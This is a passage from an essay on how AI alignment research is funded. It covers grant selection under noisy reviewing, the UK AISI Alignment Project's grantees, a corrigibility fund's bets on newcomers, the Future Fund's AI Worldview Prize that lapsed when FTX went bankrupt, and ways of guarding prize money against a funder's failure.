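Judges' errors also matter less when there are many winners. Suppose the quality of 800 applications follows a bell curve, and reviewers would pick the better of two random applications 60 percent of the time. If they could fund only one application, they would choose the best one about 2 times in 100. If they could fund 60, they would include it about 3 times in 10, but they would also fund many mediocre projects. If the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, they cost an average of £450,000 each, and the funder bears the loss when one produces nothing.

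AISI's account shows that the call reached people in other subjects, with projects in mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, study how rules and information affect people's incentives. They will apply this work to AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

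These researchers' technical work may be far from alignment, but they hold posts at some of the world's most famous universities. Another grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most prominent AI researchers. AISI chose these three projects to illustrate the range of its grants, so the recipients may be more eminent than average. But Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, describes a similar pattern. Two of its fellows were among four Canadian researchers funded, and both already held national research chairs in AI.

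Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reports that the 60 projects came from only eight countries. This could mean that reviewers favoured familiar institutions, or that most of the strong applications came from a few countries with many AI researchers. The totals for countries and institutions don't show which explanation is right, or how many applicants had worked on alignment before. AISI could publish the number of newcomers to alignment among the applicants, the shortlist and the winners. If newcomers made up half of the applicants but a tenth of the winners, for example, the call would have reached them but funded few of them.

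Harms's fund took more chances on newcomers with its much smaller grants. *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* says that many of the recipients are not established in AI safety and that there is "a good chance that they won't deliver much of import". Harms considers the number of newcomers a good sign, since one of the fund's aims is to bring outsiders into the field. But he worries that the most promising ones will leave for AI companies and make AI more capable. A retrospective award would not have helped most of these people, because they had not yet done the work.

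### Whether the money will be there

All of these designs depend on a funder who can still pay when payment is due. In September 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its mind about AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) listed the probabilities that entrants had to move. The fund estimated that if somebody developed AGI by 2070, there was a 15 percent chance that losing control of it would cause a catastrophe. An argument that moved this figure down to 7 percent or up to 35 would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3 percent or above 75 would win $1.5 million.

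The fund expected entrants to doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit to being wrong. So it arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, to review some of the entries independently. If the panel thought an entrant deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund disagreed, the entrant would still get at least $200,000. The fund also promised at least six smaller prizes, worth at least $195,000 in total, whether or not anyone changed its mind.

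None of this protected entrants from the fund's collapse. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, about seven weeks after the announcement and before the entry deadline. The fund's staff had resigned, and Nick Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, told entrants the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. He suggested they save their work for Open Philanthropy's contest the following year. The largest prizes in that contest were $50,000, a thirtieth of the Future Fund's largest.

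An organiser can reduce this risk by placing the prize money with an independent trustee before announcing the call. This matters most for a prize that may take years to award. If a funder has a 5 percent chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting ten years is only about 60 percent. Staged payments limit the loss to the remaining stages, and a grant recipient can still spend the money already received. Having several funders is also safer than relying on one. The Alignment Project has the backing of governments, charities and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so it would probably survive losing any one donor. But the company funding makes it less independent, because its researchers may need to criticise the AI systems of the companies that fund them.

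An organiser with enough money may still be unable to pay some winners. In ARC's contest, an entrant in Ukraine asked AIcrowd which documents winners would need, because some would take longer to obtain there than the 14 days the rules allowed. AIcrowd replied that it would decide the exact requirements once it knew the winners, but it kept the 14-day limit. It also confirmed that people living in areas under comprehensive sanctions could enter and keep their rank, but could not receive a prize.
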